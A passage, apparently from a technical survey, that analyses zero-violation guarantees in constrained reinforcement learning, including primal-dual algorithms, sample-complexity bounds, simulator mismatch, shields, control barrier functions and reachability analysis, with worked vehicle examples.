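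Bai and colleagues ran the algorithm 200 times for 100,000 rounds each, with and without tightening. They took $\varphi=0.2$ and set the constant $C$ to 0.02. The margin follows from the formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{2\times 0.02}{0.5}\sqrt{\frac{2\times 6\times 16\times\ln 96}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.0075.$$

The margin is very small, lowering the permitted average service probability from 0.3 to 0.29925. With it, both constraint totals averaged strictly above zero, and the reward was similar to the reward without it.

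The result supports the idea of tightening but does not test the theorem, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1. In the queue, the reward goes up to 5, and the service constraint reaches −5 when the service probability is 0.8.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable $C$ exists, but adding up the numbers in its proof gives about 750 for a problem of this size, some 37,000 times the value used in the experiment. With a constant of 750, meeting the condition that $\kappa$ be at most half of $\varphi$ would require about 800 billion samples for six states. The true constant may be much lower, since proofs of this kind are rarely tight. Still, the experiment succeeded with a margin that the theorem does not justify, and someone with a new problem would have to find the right margin by trial and error.

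An average over 200 runs also matches the theorem's weak sense of zero violation, and it doesn't show how many of the 200 policies broke a limit.

Rare harms are much harder to constrain than queues. If costs are never negative, the strict feasibility margin can't exceed the limit, so $\kappa$ can be at most half the limit. For a limit of one in a million on the scaled measure, $\kappa$ would have to be at most 0.0000005, about 15,000 times smaller than in the queue. Even with the experiment's favorable constant and only six states, this would take about 22 trillion samples from a simulator that models one-in-a-million events accurately.

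### Policies with adjustable parameters

A table with an entry for every state and action is infeasible when the states are camera images or voltages in a continuous range. In 2023, Bai and colleagues applied the same tightening to policies with adjustable parameters.

The algorithm uses the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of an update by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. For each update, it first samples many runs to estimate how much better or worse each action is than the policy's usual behaviour at the current multiplier. It fits an update direction to these estimates and moves the parameters along it. The algorithm uses more runs to estimate the policy's expected cost, and raises the multiplier if this estimate exceeds $d-\kappa$ and lowers it otherwise. Each run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, so the undiscounted sum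 of its rewards or costs is an unbiased estimate of the discounted total.

The number of updates and the number of runs per update are both of order $1/\epsilon^2$, so the total number of runs is of order $1/\epsilon^4$. An earlier algorithm of the same type, which did not tighten the constraint and guaranteed only near feasibility, had a bound of order $1/\epsilon^6$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring all other factors, the new bound is 10,000 runs instead of a million. The improvement comes from a sharper analysis and does not depend on the tightened constraint. Halving the strict feasibility margin multiplies the bound by 16, compared with 4 for CSPDA.

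"Zero" means something different in this paper: the theorem guarantees only that the expected cost, averaged over all the policies tried, is within the limit. The learner that uses A in 453 of 1,000 episodes also meets this condition. The theorem's statement has no expectation over training runs, but the bounds leading up to it do, so it is probably safest to read the guarantee as an average over runs too.

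Choosing $\kappa$ is a bigger difficulty. Every error in CSPDA shrinks with more data, but here some error remains however long training lasts, because the family of policies may not be able to represent the best policy or even the best update direction. The margin $\kappa$ has to cover this error, so its formula includes the term $\varphi\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ bounds the squared error in fitting the update direction, measured on the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would visit. Nobody knows this bound before solving the problem. If the designer assumes 0.01 and the true value is 0.04, that part of the margin is half the size it should be and the proof no longer applies. Assuming a large enough value restores the guarantee but reduces the reward.

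The reward bound also has leftover terms, including one of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$ and another of order $\epsilon_{\text{bias2}}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon_{\text{bias2}}$ is the largest error in any action's probability when the policy family imitates an arbitrary policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, an $\epsilon_{\text{bias2}}$ of 0.001 produces a term of order 10, while the largest possible total reward is 100. Bai and colleagues name these assumptions as the main limitation of their work.

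They also list the algorithm as needing no generative model, but its procedure for estimating values takes one as an input because it has to start runs from chosen states and actions. For a vehicle or a grid, this again means training in a simulator.

The experiment uses a randomly generated problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.8. The policy has 35 features for 50 state-action pairs, so it can't represent every possible policy. After 7,000 updates, the version with $\kappa=0.5$ ended with no constraint violation, while the version with $\kappa=0$ still had some. Their rewards were similar.

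A margin of 0.5 is large for this problem. The constraint values at each step range from −0.71 to 0.29, so a policy's discounted total can be inside the limit by at most 1.45, and the margin takes up at least a third of that room. On the scale used for the queue, this margin equals 0.1, about 13 times the margin used there. The test confirms that a generous margin prevents violations in a small problem. It doesn't show how to choose the margin when the approximation error is unknown, which is harder.

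### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Bai and colleagues also extended CSPDA to *concave utilities*, which can express some goals that depend on the whole occupancy measure and can't be written as a sum of rewards for single steps. One example is visiting all parts of a building about equally often, because the value of another visit to a room depends on how often the agent goes elsewhere. Another is the earlier constraint on staying close to a demonstration.

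The mixing argument carries over to concave functions with little change, because a concave function's value at a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values at the components. If the safest occupancy measure gets a weight of $\kappa/\varphi$ and the best gets the rest, the mixture still meets the tightened constraint and still loses at most a fraction $\kappa/\varphi$ of the difference in utility between the two.

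The extension covers more problems, but it does no more to ensure that individual runs are safe. An occupancy measure averages over runs, so a robot that spends half its runs entirely in the east wing and the other half in the west wing counts as visiting both equally. If the constraint is meant to ensure that each wing is inspected daily, this robot satisfies the formula even though it skips one wing in every run.

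### How the algorithms compare

In their paper on CSPDA, Bai and colleagues name one earlier algorithm with zero violation, Triple-Q (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021). Triple-Q is *model-free*, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities, and it learns by acting in the environment. Bai and colleagues calculate that Triple-Q needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ samples, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for CSPDA.

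According to the same paper's comparison table, a primal-dual algorithm by Liu and colleagues also achieves zero violation at order $1/\epsilon^2$. CSPDA improves on that algorithm because its bound is linear rather than cubic in the number of states, which makes a factor of 36 difference for the six-state queue.

The table below gives the bounds as Bai and colleagues report them, without logarithms. The numbers in the third column ignore everything except $\epsilon$.

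| Algorithm | Order of samples needed | At $\epsilon=0.1$ | Main requirements | What "zero" applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPDA | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | 100 | Generative model; a table of all states and actions; known feasibility margin | Expected cost of the delivered policy, averaged over training runs |
| Natural-gradient version | $\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)^8\epsilon^4}$ | 10,000 | Runs from chosen states; a rich policy family with known approximation error; known feasibility margin | Average expected cost of all policies tried |
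| Triple-Q | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert^{2.5}\lvert A\rvert^{2.5}}{(1-\gamma)^{18.5}\epsilon^5}$ | 100,000 | Learning by acting; a table of all states and actions | Mixture of the training policies |
| Liu and colleagues, primal-dual | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert^{3}\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | 100 | Learning by acting, with estimated transition probabilities | Mixture of the training policies |

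Bai and colleagues converted the last two rows from results about the reward lost during training in episodes of fixed length. To get sample counts, they considered the mixture of the training policies and replaced the episode length with $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is a reasonable way to put different results on one scale, but it can exaggerate the counts. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor for Triple-Q alone is $10^{37}$, which is not a realistic forecast of how long the algorithm would run.

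Access to a generative model matters more in practice than the difference in exponents. CSPDA can sample any state and action, whereas Triple-Q and the algorithm of Liu and colleagues have to reach each state by acting. This is a harder problem, which helps explain why Triple-Q needs more samples. An engineer with a good simulator would choose CSPDA for a small problem, but one who has to learn on the real system can't use it.

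The 2023 paper adds two more zero-violation algorithms to the comparison, neither of which needs a generative model. Both use *softmax* policies, which turn adjustable scores into action probabilities. Bai and colleagues report a bound of order $1/\epsilon^3$ for one, a policy mirror descent method, and $1/\epsilon^6$ for the other, which learns the policy and its value estimates together from a continuing stream of experience. Across the comparison, the zero-violation bounds at $\epsilon=0.1$ range from 100 samples to a million.

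## What a zero-violation guarantee requires

CSPDA needs a simulator and a feasibility margin that the designer knows before training starts. An algorithm that must stay within the limit during training needs more, because a learner on a real road or grid has to judge whether an action is safe before seeing its effects.

### What a learner cannot find out by trying

Suppose a delivery vehicle can drive around a frozen lake or straight across it. The vehicle can't tell from the shore whether the ice is thick enough to hold it, and the only way to find out is to cross. If it must never fall through, it must always drive around, even if the ice is thick, and a better algorithm would not change that.

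Allowing a small failure probability hardly helps. Until the learner first crosses the ice, it receives the same data whether the ice is thin or thick, so it must be equally likely to cross in either case. If it may fall through thin ice in at most 5% of training runs, then it never crosses in at least 95% of the runs on thick ice.

A limit on expected cost allows more risk. Suppose the route around the lake has an expected cost of 1 from minor hazards, falling through the ice costs 100, and the limit is 2. A policy that crosses with probability $p$ has an expected cost of at most $(1-p)+100p$, which stays within the limit if $p$ is at most 1/99. At $p = 1/99$, the chance that the vehicle has crossed at least once is 63% after 99 trips and over 99% after 500. If the ice is thin, the vehicle has almost certainly fallen through after 500 trips, but its hard violation is zero because every policy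 it ran was within the limit.

The speed of learning depends on the gap between the safe route's cost and the limit, and on how bad the worst outcome is. If falling through cost 10,000, the vehicle could cross only once in 9,999 trips. If the safe route already cost 2, the vehicle could not cross at all. One safe crossing rules out thin ice only if thin ice always breaks. If thin ice breaks one time in ten, the vehicle needs 29 safe crossings to rule it out with 95% confidence, which takes about 2,900 trips at a rate of one crossing every 99 trips.

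Other kinds of prior knowledge can replace this gap. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* notes that avoiding violations in practice often depends on assumptions about the particular system. Some earlier work assumes that danger varies in a regular way between similar situations, which would let the vehicle learn from the ice at the edge. Other work gives the learner a safe action for every state.

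### Starting from a safe policy

In the first episode the learner has no data, so the policy it runs must be safe in every environment the designer considers possible. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls a known safe policy necessary for this kind of learning. That policy doesn't have to perform well, so a slow, cautious controller that engineers designed by hand would do.

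OptPess-LP, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, starts from such a policy, $\pi_0$, whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. Its name is short for "optimistic pessimism" and "linear programming". Before each episode, it does the following:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all the data so far.
2. Add an allowance for uncertainty to every estimated cost, and a larger one to every estimated reward. Both shrink with the inverse square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step.
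3. Calculate the cost of $\pi_0$ from these raised estimates. If it is at or above the halfway point between $c_0$ and $d$, run $\pi_0$ again.
4. Otherwise, consider all policies whose raised cost is at most $d$, use a linear program to find the one with the highest raised reward, and run it.

Efroni and colleagues subtracted the allowance from the estimated cost. With an allowance of 4, a policy with an estimated cost of 13 counted as 9 and passed a limit of 10. Here the allowance is added instead, so the same policy counts as 17 and fails. A policy with an estimated cost of 5 counts as 9 and passes.

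Suppose a learner choosing between policies A and B, with the limit at 10, knows that B has zero cost and that no policy has a cost above 100. It can start by running A with probability 10%. Once its data lower the upper bound on A's cost to 40, it can raise the probability to 25%, and once the bound falls to 25, it can raise the probability to 40%. The expected cost approaches 10 from below, whereas the ordinary primal-dual learner began with five episodes of A in a row. Each episode of A still has a cost of 20, which is above the limit.

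The extra optimism about reward compensates for the pessimism about cost. The best permitted policy is safe, but it may fail the test in the fourth step while the estimates are poor. The proof therefore uses a mixture that chooses at random between that policy and $\pi_0$, with probabilities set so that the mixture just passes. The reward allowance must be large enough to make this mixture look at least as good as the best permitted policy. A smaller gap between $c_0$ and $d$ requires a larger allowance.

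Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $K$ the number of episodes. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost of at most $d$, and the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K}+\frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{\min\{(d-c_0)^2,\;d-c_0\}},$$

leaving out logarithms. Regret still grows like $\sqrt K$, as in the earlier algorithms that allowed violations.

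The second term comes from the initial phase, in which the learner runs only $\pi_0$. Liu and colleagues bound the length of this phase by a multiple of $H^4|S|^3|A|/\min\{(d-c_0)^2,d-c_0\}$. With ten steps, ten states, five actions and $d-c_0=1$, this is 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm's own settings give a similar figure. In this example, the allowance on each cost is 101 times the basic uncertainty. Suppose $\pi_0$ passes through the same ten state-action pairs in every episode, which is the easiest case, and training lasts a billion episodes with $\delta=0.05$. The ten allowances then fall below half the gap only after about 140 million episodes. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second would need four and a half years of continuous driving to confirm the safety of a policy already known to be safe. A practitioner would shrink the allowances,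 but then the theorem would no longer apply.

### Faster learning and larger problems

Liu and colleagues reported no experiments with OptPess-LP. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, the algorithm kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches, and regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a long time before its growth slowed.

Their alternative, DOPE, still needs $\pi_0$ and $c_0$ and is still pessimistic about costs, but it adds another source of optimism. When it plans, it may assume any transition probabilities that the data have not ruled out, as well as higher rewards. This makes unfamiliar actions more attractive and speeds up exploration. DOPE also uses a narrower uncertainty range for a transition when the estimated probability is close to 0 or 1, because such estimates vary less. Its regret bound is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$, or about 3 with ten states,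 and it easily outperformed the earlier algorithms in simulations.

Both algorithms solve a linear program that grows with the number of states, so neither can handle camera images. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction for problems in which the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear functions of $m$ known features of each state and action. An observation in one state then provides information about other states with similar features.

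The learner scores each action by adding an optimistic reward estimate to $\lambda$ times a pessimistic safety estimate, then turns the scores into probabilities. Before each episode, it checks whether the policy with $\lambda=0$ passes the pessimistic test. If not, it repeatedly halves the range of $\lambda$ to search for the smallest value that passes. If the largest allowed value fails, it runs the safe policy. $\lambda$ serves as a Lagrange multiplier, but the learner calculates it before acting instead of raising it after a violation.

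With high probability, every policy stays within the limit and regret grows like $\sqrt K$, regardless of the number of states. The number of episodes that need the safe policy is at most of order $m^3H^4/\xi^2$ times a logarithm, where $\xi$ is the safe policy's distance from the limit. With $m = 10$ features, $H = 10$ steps and $\xi = 1$, $m^3H^4/\xi^2$ is 10 million. It would be 1.25 billion with a separate feature for each of the 50 state-action pairs in the previous example, so the method is useful only when a few features describe many states.

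The result covers a single constraint and assumes that every episode starts in the same state. With several constraints, $\lambda$ is a list of numbers, so the learner cannot find the right values by halving one range. This case remains unsolved, as does the case in which an adversary chooses the starting state. In the reported experiments, the algorithm never violated the constraint, while an earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem did.

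Kitamura and colleagues argue that requiring safety at every time step can be too strict. Their example is a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain its battery. This is a good reason to limit total energy use over a flight, but their constraint limits only the *expected* total, so the drone could still run out of power on some flights.

### Knowing that a safe policy exists

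Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for cases where a designer knows that some policy achieves a cost $c_0$ below the limit but doesn't have such a policy. The algorithm needs only the value of $c_0$.

The algorithm subtracts the allowance from estimated costs, as Efroni and colleagues did, and adds pessimism by tightening the constraint. Unlike the fixed margin $\kappa$, its margin $\epsilon_k$ starts large and shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ over the episodes. The sum of these margins grows like $\sqrt K$, fast enough to offset the accumulated estimation errors and the growth of the multiplier. The signed violation therefore stays below a constant however long training lasts, and the regret is of the same order as for OptPess-LP. Each policy update also takes less computation, because it solves an ordinary planning problem rather than a linear program.

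Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in early episodes. Their bound allows violations for a very long time, since it depends on when the margin falls to half the gap between $c_0$ and $d$, and the margin starts at

$$\epsilon_1\approx 143{,}000$$

in the example with ten steps, ten states and five actions, taking $\delta=0.05$. No episode can cost more than 10, so no policy meets the tightened constraint at first. The margin falls to half the gap of 1 only after about 200 billion episodes. The constant in the theorem is at least in proportion to that number, so for any realistic amount of training it exceeds the largest violation that could possibly occur. It establishes that the violation eventually stops growing, which is useful to a theorist, but a vehicle manufacturer couldn't rely on it.

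### Room below the limit

All of these algorithms need Slater's condition, which fails when the limit is zero and the cost is never negative, as in "never crash". Tightening the limit below zero would require a policy with a negative expected number of crashes. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by defining the limit as greater than zero.

The guarantee is formally available for a tiny positive limit, such as one crash in a million episodes, but it has no practical use there. With that limit, the gap $d-c_0$ is at most $10^{-6}$. The bound on OptPess-LP's initial phase grows with the inverse square of a small gap, so the 50 million episodes become $5\times10^{19}$, which would take more than a trillion years at one episode a second.

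Another way to create room is to let costs be negative. Suppose a crash costs 1 and a trip without a crash costs −0.01. A policy that never crashes then has an average cost of −0.01, which is strictly below the limit of zero, so Slater's condition holds. But a policy that crashes on 0.9% of trips also stays below the limit, because the safe trips offset the crashes. The designer has in effect set a positive limit of about 1% on the crash rate.

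To guarantee zero violations, a designer can forbid every action that might lead to harm and let the learner choose freely among the rest. Methods that enforce a constraint at every time step use this approach, which requires no multiplier or margin. However, the designer has to know which outcomes are possible, and data alone cannot establish that. Three million trials without a crash show with 95% confidence that the probability of a crash per trial is at most about one in a million, but no number of trials can show that it is zero.

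With several constraints, one policy must be strictly inside all of them at once. A parked car, for example, easily meets a limit on collisions but not one on delay. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) measures how far each policy is inside its nearest limit and defines the margin as the largest such distance over all policies. If the best policy by this measure is inside three limits by 5, 3 and 0.1, the margin is only 0.1.

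According to the same paper, the margin is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound will do, although using one requires more data. If the data requirement grows with the inverse square of the margin, assuming a margin of 0.1 when the true margin is 1 multiplies the requirement by 100. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate the margin $\zeta$ to within a factor of two, using on the order of $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples from a simulator. With 50 state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 50 million samples for a margin of 1 and 500 billion for a margin of 0.01. If the margin is zero, the formula gives no finite number.

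### More data

Vaswani and colleagues showed that allowing a small violation makes the problem much easier than the bounds of Bai and colleagues suggested, and that a better algorithm can take advantage of this. Those earlier bounds had made guaranteeing zero violation look only slightly harder than allowing a small one.

They proved that a learner with a simulator can find an $\epsilon$-optimal and $\epsilon$-feasible policy from about as many samples as an unconstrained problem needs, whatever the margin. For zero violation, they proved that any algorithm that succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs at least on the order of

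$$\frac{|S||A|\,\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples in the worst case. Their own algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the lower bound is close to the true requirement. On the same scale, the bound for CSPDA has $(1-\gamma)^6$ in the denominator, which makes it 100 times larger at $\gamma=0.99$.

A small error in an estimated cost can force a learner to give up a lot of reward. Suppose the limit is 10 and the best policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of exactly 10. The learner's estimate of this cost may be off by 0.1, so it must allow for a cost of 10.1. If it can mix this policy with a safe one whose cost and reward are both 0, it can run the better policy about 99% of the time, losing a reward of about 1. But if the safe policy has a cost of 9 and still has no reward, the learner can run the better policy only about 91% of the time, losing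 a reward of about 9. If a violation of 0.1 were allowed, it could run the better policy every time and lose no reward.

To keep the loss of reward below $\epsilon$, the learner therefore has to estimate the cost to within about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. With $\epsilon=1$, $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 0.01, which is 100 times as precise as estimating the cost to within $\epsilon$ and so takes 10,000 times as much data.

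The proof of the lower bound uses a family of problems with the same states, actions and rewards. From the starting state, the agent can reach many similar states, each with several actions, and one action in one of these states has slightly different transition probabilities from the rest. An algorithm has to test every action often enough to detect this difference, because missing it means breaking the limit or losing too much reward. Real problems usually have more structure, so they may need far less data.

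Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) covers problems with $m$ known features and a simulator, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* covers learners that have to act in the environment. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Data needed if a violation of $\epsilon$ is allowed | Data needed for zero violation | Source |
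|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, table of states and actions | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ samples | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}$ samples | Vaswani and colleagues |
| Simulator, $m$ features | $\dfrac{m^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ samples | $\dfrac{m^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2\zeta^2}$ samples | Liu, Yang and Vaswani |
| Learning by acting, $H$ steps per episode | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H^3}{\epsilon^2}$ episodes | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H^5}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2}$ episodes | *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* |

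In every row, requiring zero violation multiplies the data needed by the square of the ratio of the horizon to the margin, where the horizon is $H$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a horizon of 100, the factor is 10,000 with a margin of 1 and 100 with a margin of 10. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also proves a bound that grows like $1/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for long-run averages, using a limit stricter by $\epsilon\zeta/32$.

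These rates apply to the final policy. The algorithm in the last row underestimates costs while it learns, and its guarantee during training limits only the signed violation. With ten steps, ten states, five actions, a margin of 1 and $\epsilon=1$, it needs about 5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The regret bound for OptPess-LP guarantees an average reward loss of 1 only after about 6 billion episodes. Part of this difference comes from a less precise analysis, so it overstates how many more episodes are needed for safety during training. Kitamura and colleagues note that every existing algorithm that is safe during training has a regret bound of order $\sqrt K/\xi$, and that nobody knows whether the division by $\xi$ can be avoided.

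When a harm is rare, most of the data is needed because of its rarity. Suppose the limit is one crash in a million episodes of 100 steps. A permitted violation of 1 would be meaningless here, so a fair comparison might allow a violation of $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the limit. By the formulas in the last row, this takes about $10^{20}$ episodes for each state-action pair. Zero violation, with a margin of $10^{-6}$ and a reward within 1 of the best, takes about $10^{22}$. That is 100 times as many episodes, but neither number is close to feasible without further knowledge of the system.

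### A correct model and a correct cost

When an algorithm learns from a simulator, its zero-violation guarantee applies to that simulator. Liu, Yang and Vaswani point out that a simulator is sometimes the task itself, as with a computer game, and sometimes only a stand-in for the real task, as with CARLA, a driving simulator for training autonomous vehicles.

Small errors in a simulator can add up. Suppose a real vehicle has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering an unsafe condition that lasts for the rest of the trip, such as a blocked sensor, at a cost of 1 per step. If the simulator leaves this out, a policy may have a simulated cost of zero and a real discounted cost of about 9 at $\gamma=0.99$. In general, if simulated and real probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every set of next states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can differ by up to

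$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is 9.9 for an error of 0.001, so a policy that exactly meets a limit of 10 in the simulator could reach almost 20 on the road.

The margins in the zero-violation theorems don't cover the difference between the simulator and the real system, because their size depends on the number of samples. In CSPDA, quadrupling the number of samples halves the margin $\kappa$. More simulated data therefore reduce uncertainty about the simulator but leave less room for its mismatch with the real system.

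*Robust* constrained MDPs address this by requiring the limit to hold for every model in a set $\mathcal P$ that the designer considers possible:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r^P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c^P(\pi)\le d.$$

Here $J_r^P$ and $J_c^P$ are the expected reward and cost under the transition probabilities $P$. Suppose the simulator gives policy A a cost of 20, but the designer believes the real cost could be from 16 to 25. A robust controller runs A at most 40% of the time, so that the expected cost is at most 10 even in the worst case. The controller's expected reward falls from 5 to 4. If the real cost of A is 30, the expected cost is 12, and the guarantee fails because the real cost is outside the range the designer assumed.

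Choosing the set of models is the main difficulty. A larger set covers more errors but lowers the reward. It also reduces the feasibility margin, because some policy has to stay strictly inside the limit under every model. Using several models makes the mathematics harder too. A single policy can replace a coin toss between two others, but its action probabilities depend on how often each of them visits each state, which depends on the model. A policy that matches the coin toss under one model may not match it under another, so the linear program for a single known model no longer solves the problem.

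OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid simulator error by learning from the real system. Their pessimism protects against every model consistent with the data, provided that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout training. If a vehicle learns for a million episodes in summer, its allowances for uncertainty become small. When the roads freeze, its estimates become wrong but the allowances stay small, so the algorithm may accept policies that are no longer safe. For the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, the linear formulas must also be correct, because it uses observations from one state to make estimates about another.

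These algorithms also rely on the designer's claims about the safe policy. If $\pi_0$ actually exceeds the limit, OptPess-LP still runs it throughout the initial phase, which could mean 140 million unsafe episodes in the example above. A smaller mistake can keep the learner safe but prevent it from improving. Suppose the limit is 10 and the designer reports a cost of 9 for $\pi_0$, when it is really 9.8. The learner waits for its pessimistic estimate to fall below 9.5, but with high probability this estimate never falls below the true cost, so the learner runs the safe policy forever and earns no more reward than before.

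Measurement errors matter if they don't average out. Liu and colleagues assume that each observed cost equals the true cost plus random noise with an average of zero. A sensor whose high and low errors cancel on average satisfies this assumption, and more data reduce the effect of those errors. A sensor that fails to record one near miss in ten violates it, because its readings are too low on average. When the measured cost is 10, the true cost is about 11.1, and collecting more episodes doesn't correct the error.

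A consistent error in the cost is easier to correct than an error in the transition probabilities. If the recorded cost is too low by at most $b$ per step, the discounted total is too low by at most $b/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the designer can compensate for a cost error of 0.001 by lowering the limit by 0.1, compared with 9.9 for a transition error of the same size.

This works only if the designer can say how large the error might be. Suppose the cost function records collisions but not cyclists that a vehicle forces off the road without touching them. An unrecorded event that should have a cost of 1 could then occur at any step, and the correction would be 100, far more than the limit. A learner that saves time by passing cyclists too closely would have a recorded cost of zero, and every theorem about zero violation would still hold.

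## Methods that enforce a constraint at every time step

A limit that must hold at every time step depends only on which outcomes are possible, whereas a limit on expected cost also depends on how likely they are. A controller can therefore respect a per-step limit without knowing any probabilities, but it has to look ahead, because a crash becomes unavoidable well before it happens.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs $20^2/(2\times 8)=25$ m to stop. If the gap is 24 m, a collision is already certain, because even with full braking the car reaches the obstacle at 4 m/s. The controller should therefore test whether the gap after the next action will still be at least the stopping distance.

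Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and the gap is 27.5 m. Holding its speed for one step leaves 25.5 m, which is enough to stop. Accelerating at 3 m/s² leaves almost the same gap but raises the stopping distance to nearly 25.8 m, so this action fails the test. If the car holds its speed, it has to brake at about 6 m/s² or harder in the next step.

### Sets that a controller can stay in forever

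The combinations of gap and speed that pass this test form a *controlled-invariant set*. From any state in such a set, at least one action is certain to keep the system in the set. In this example, full braking is always such an action.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) starts from the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. An action is safe if every next state with positive probability lies in this set. A controller that begins in the set and takes only safe actions therefore never fails in any run, from the first step of training onward.

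A *safety filter* applies the test to each action that a learner proposes. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces the others. The learner can use any algorithm, including a primal-dual method, and can even be untrained. The hard part is finding the set, because most systems have no formula for it. Braking has one, and responsibility-sensitive safety, a collection of rules for autonomous vehicles, relies on similar formulas.

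### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a finite model of the system. The computation starts with all states that are not failures and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action could lead to a failure or a deleted state, until no such states remain.

For example, suppose a car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by at most 1, then moves that many cells, and it crashes if there are fewer free cells ahead than that. The first pass deletes the states with speed 2 and no free cells ahead, and those with speed 3 and fewer than two. The second pass deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because even the slowest move from there leads to speed 2 with no free cells. The third pass deletes nothing. The car therefore needs at least one free cell at speed 2 and three at speed 3, and the shield blocks any action that would leave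 it with fewer.

The result is exact for the finite model, but it applies to a real car only if the model includes everything the car and its surroundings can do, with all rounding on the cautious side. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Using six variables for a car's own motion and four for one nearby vehicle, with ten possible values each, gives ten billion states.

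### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ measures how far a state is inside the safe set. It is zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the car, $h$ can be the gap minus the stopping distance. In discrete time, each action must satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1.$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. The parameter $\eta$ limits how quickly the state may approach the boundary. At a gap of 28 m and a speed of 20 m/s, $h$ is 3. With $\eta=1$, the car may hold its speed, which lowers $h$ to 1. With $\eta=0.5$, $h$ may fall no lower than 1.5, so the car has to brake at about 2 m/s². A smaller $\eta$ therefore gives earlier and gentler braking, but the filter intervenes more often.

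When a proposed action fails the condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

$$\min_a\;\|a-a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

and to the physical limits of the brakes or motors. If $h$ is linear in the state and the next state is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every time step. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) points out that an efficient solution still depends on this kind of linearity in the action.

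After a breach, when $h$ is negative, the condition also requires each step to shrink the breach by at least a fraction $\eta$. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (2018) lists this as one advantage of barrier functions. Another is that they change the policy only when a violation is imminent, so an inaccurate model interferes less with learning.

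The guarantee requires a valid barrier function, one for which some available action always satisfies the condition. The gap alone would not be a valid barrier for the car, because braking changes the speed at once but the gap only later. Engineers often derive barriers in continuous time, but a learned controller acts in discrete steps. At 20 m/s and ten decisions a second, the car travels 2 m between checks. *CBF-RL* (2025), which filters actions during training, includes a theorem on when a continuous-time guarantee still holds in discrete time.

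Designers can instead add a barrier term to the reward, as some work on load shedding does. The agent may then violate the constraint if the rest of the reward outweighs that term.

### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates the safe set instead of relying on an engineer to supply it. Let $\ell(s)$ measure the harm in state $s$, with positive values for unsafe states. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define the value of a state as the worst harm that the best possible policy would incur from there, and the value of an action in the same way:

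$$V(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0}\ell(s_t),\qquad Q(s,a)=\max\big\{\ell(s),\;\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big\},$$

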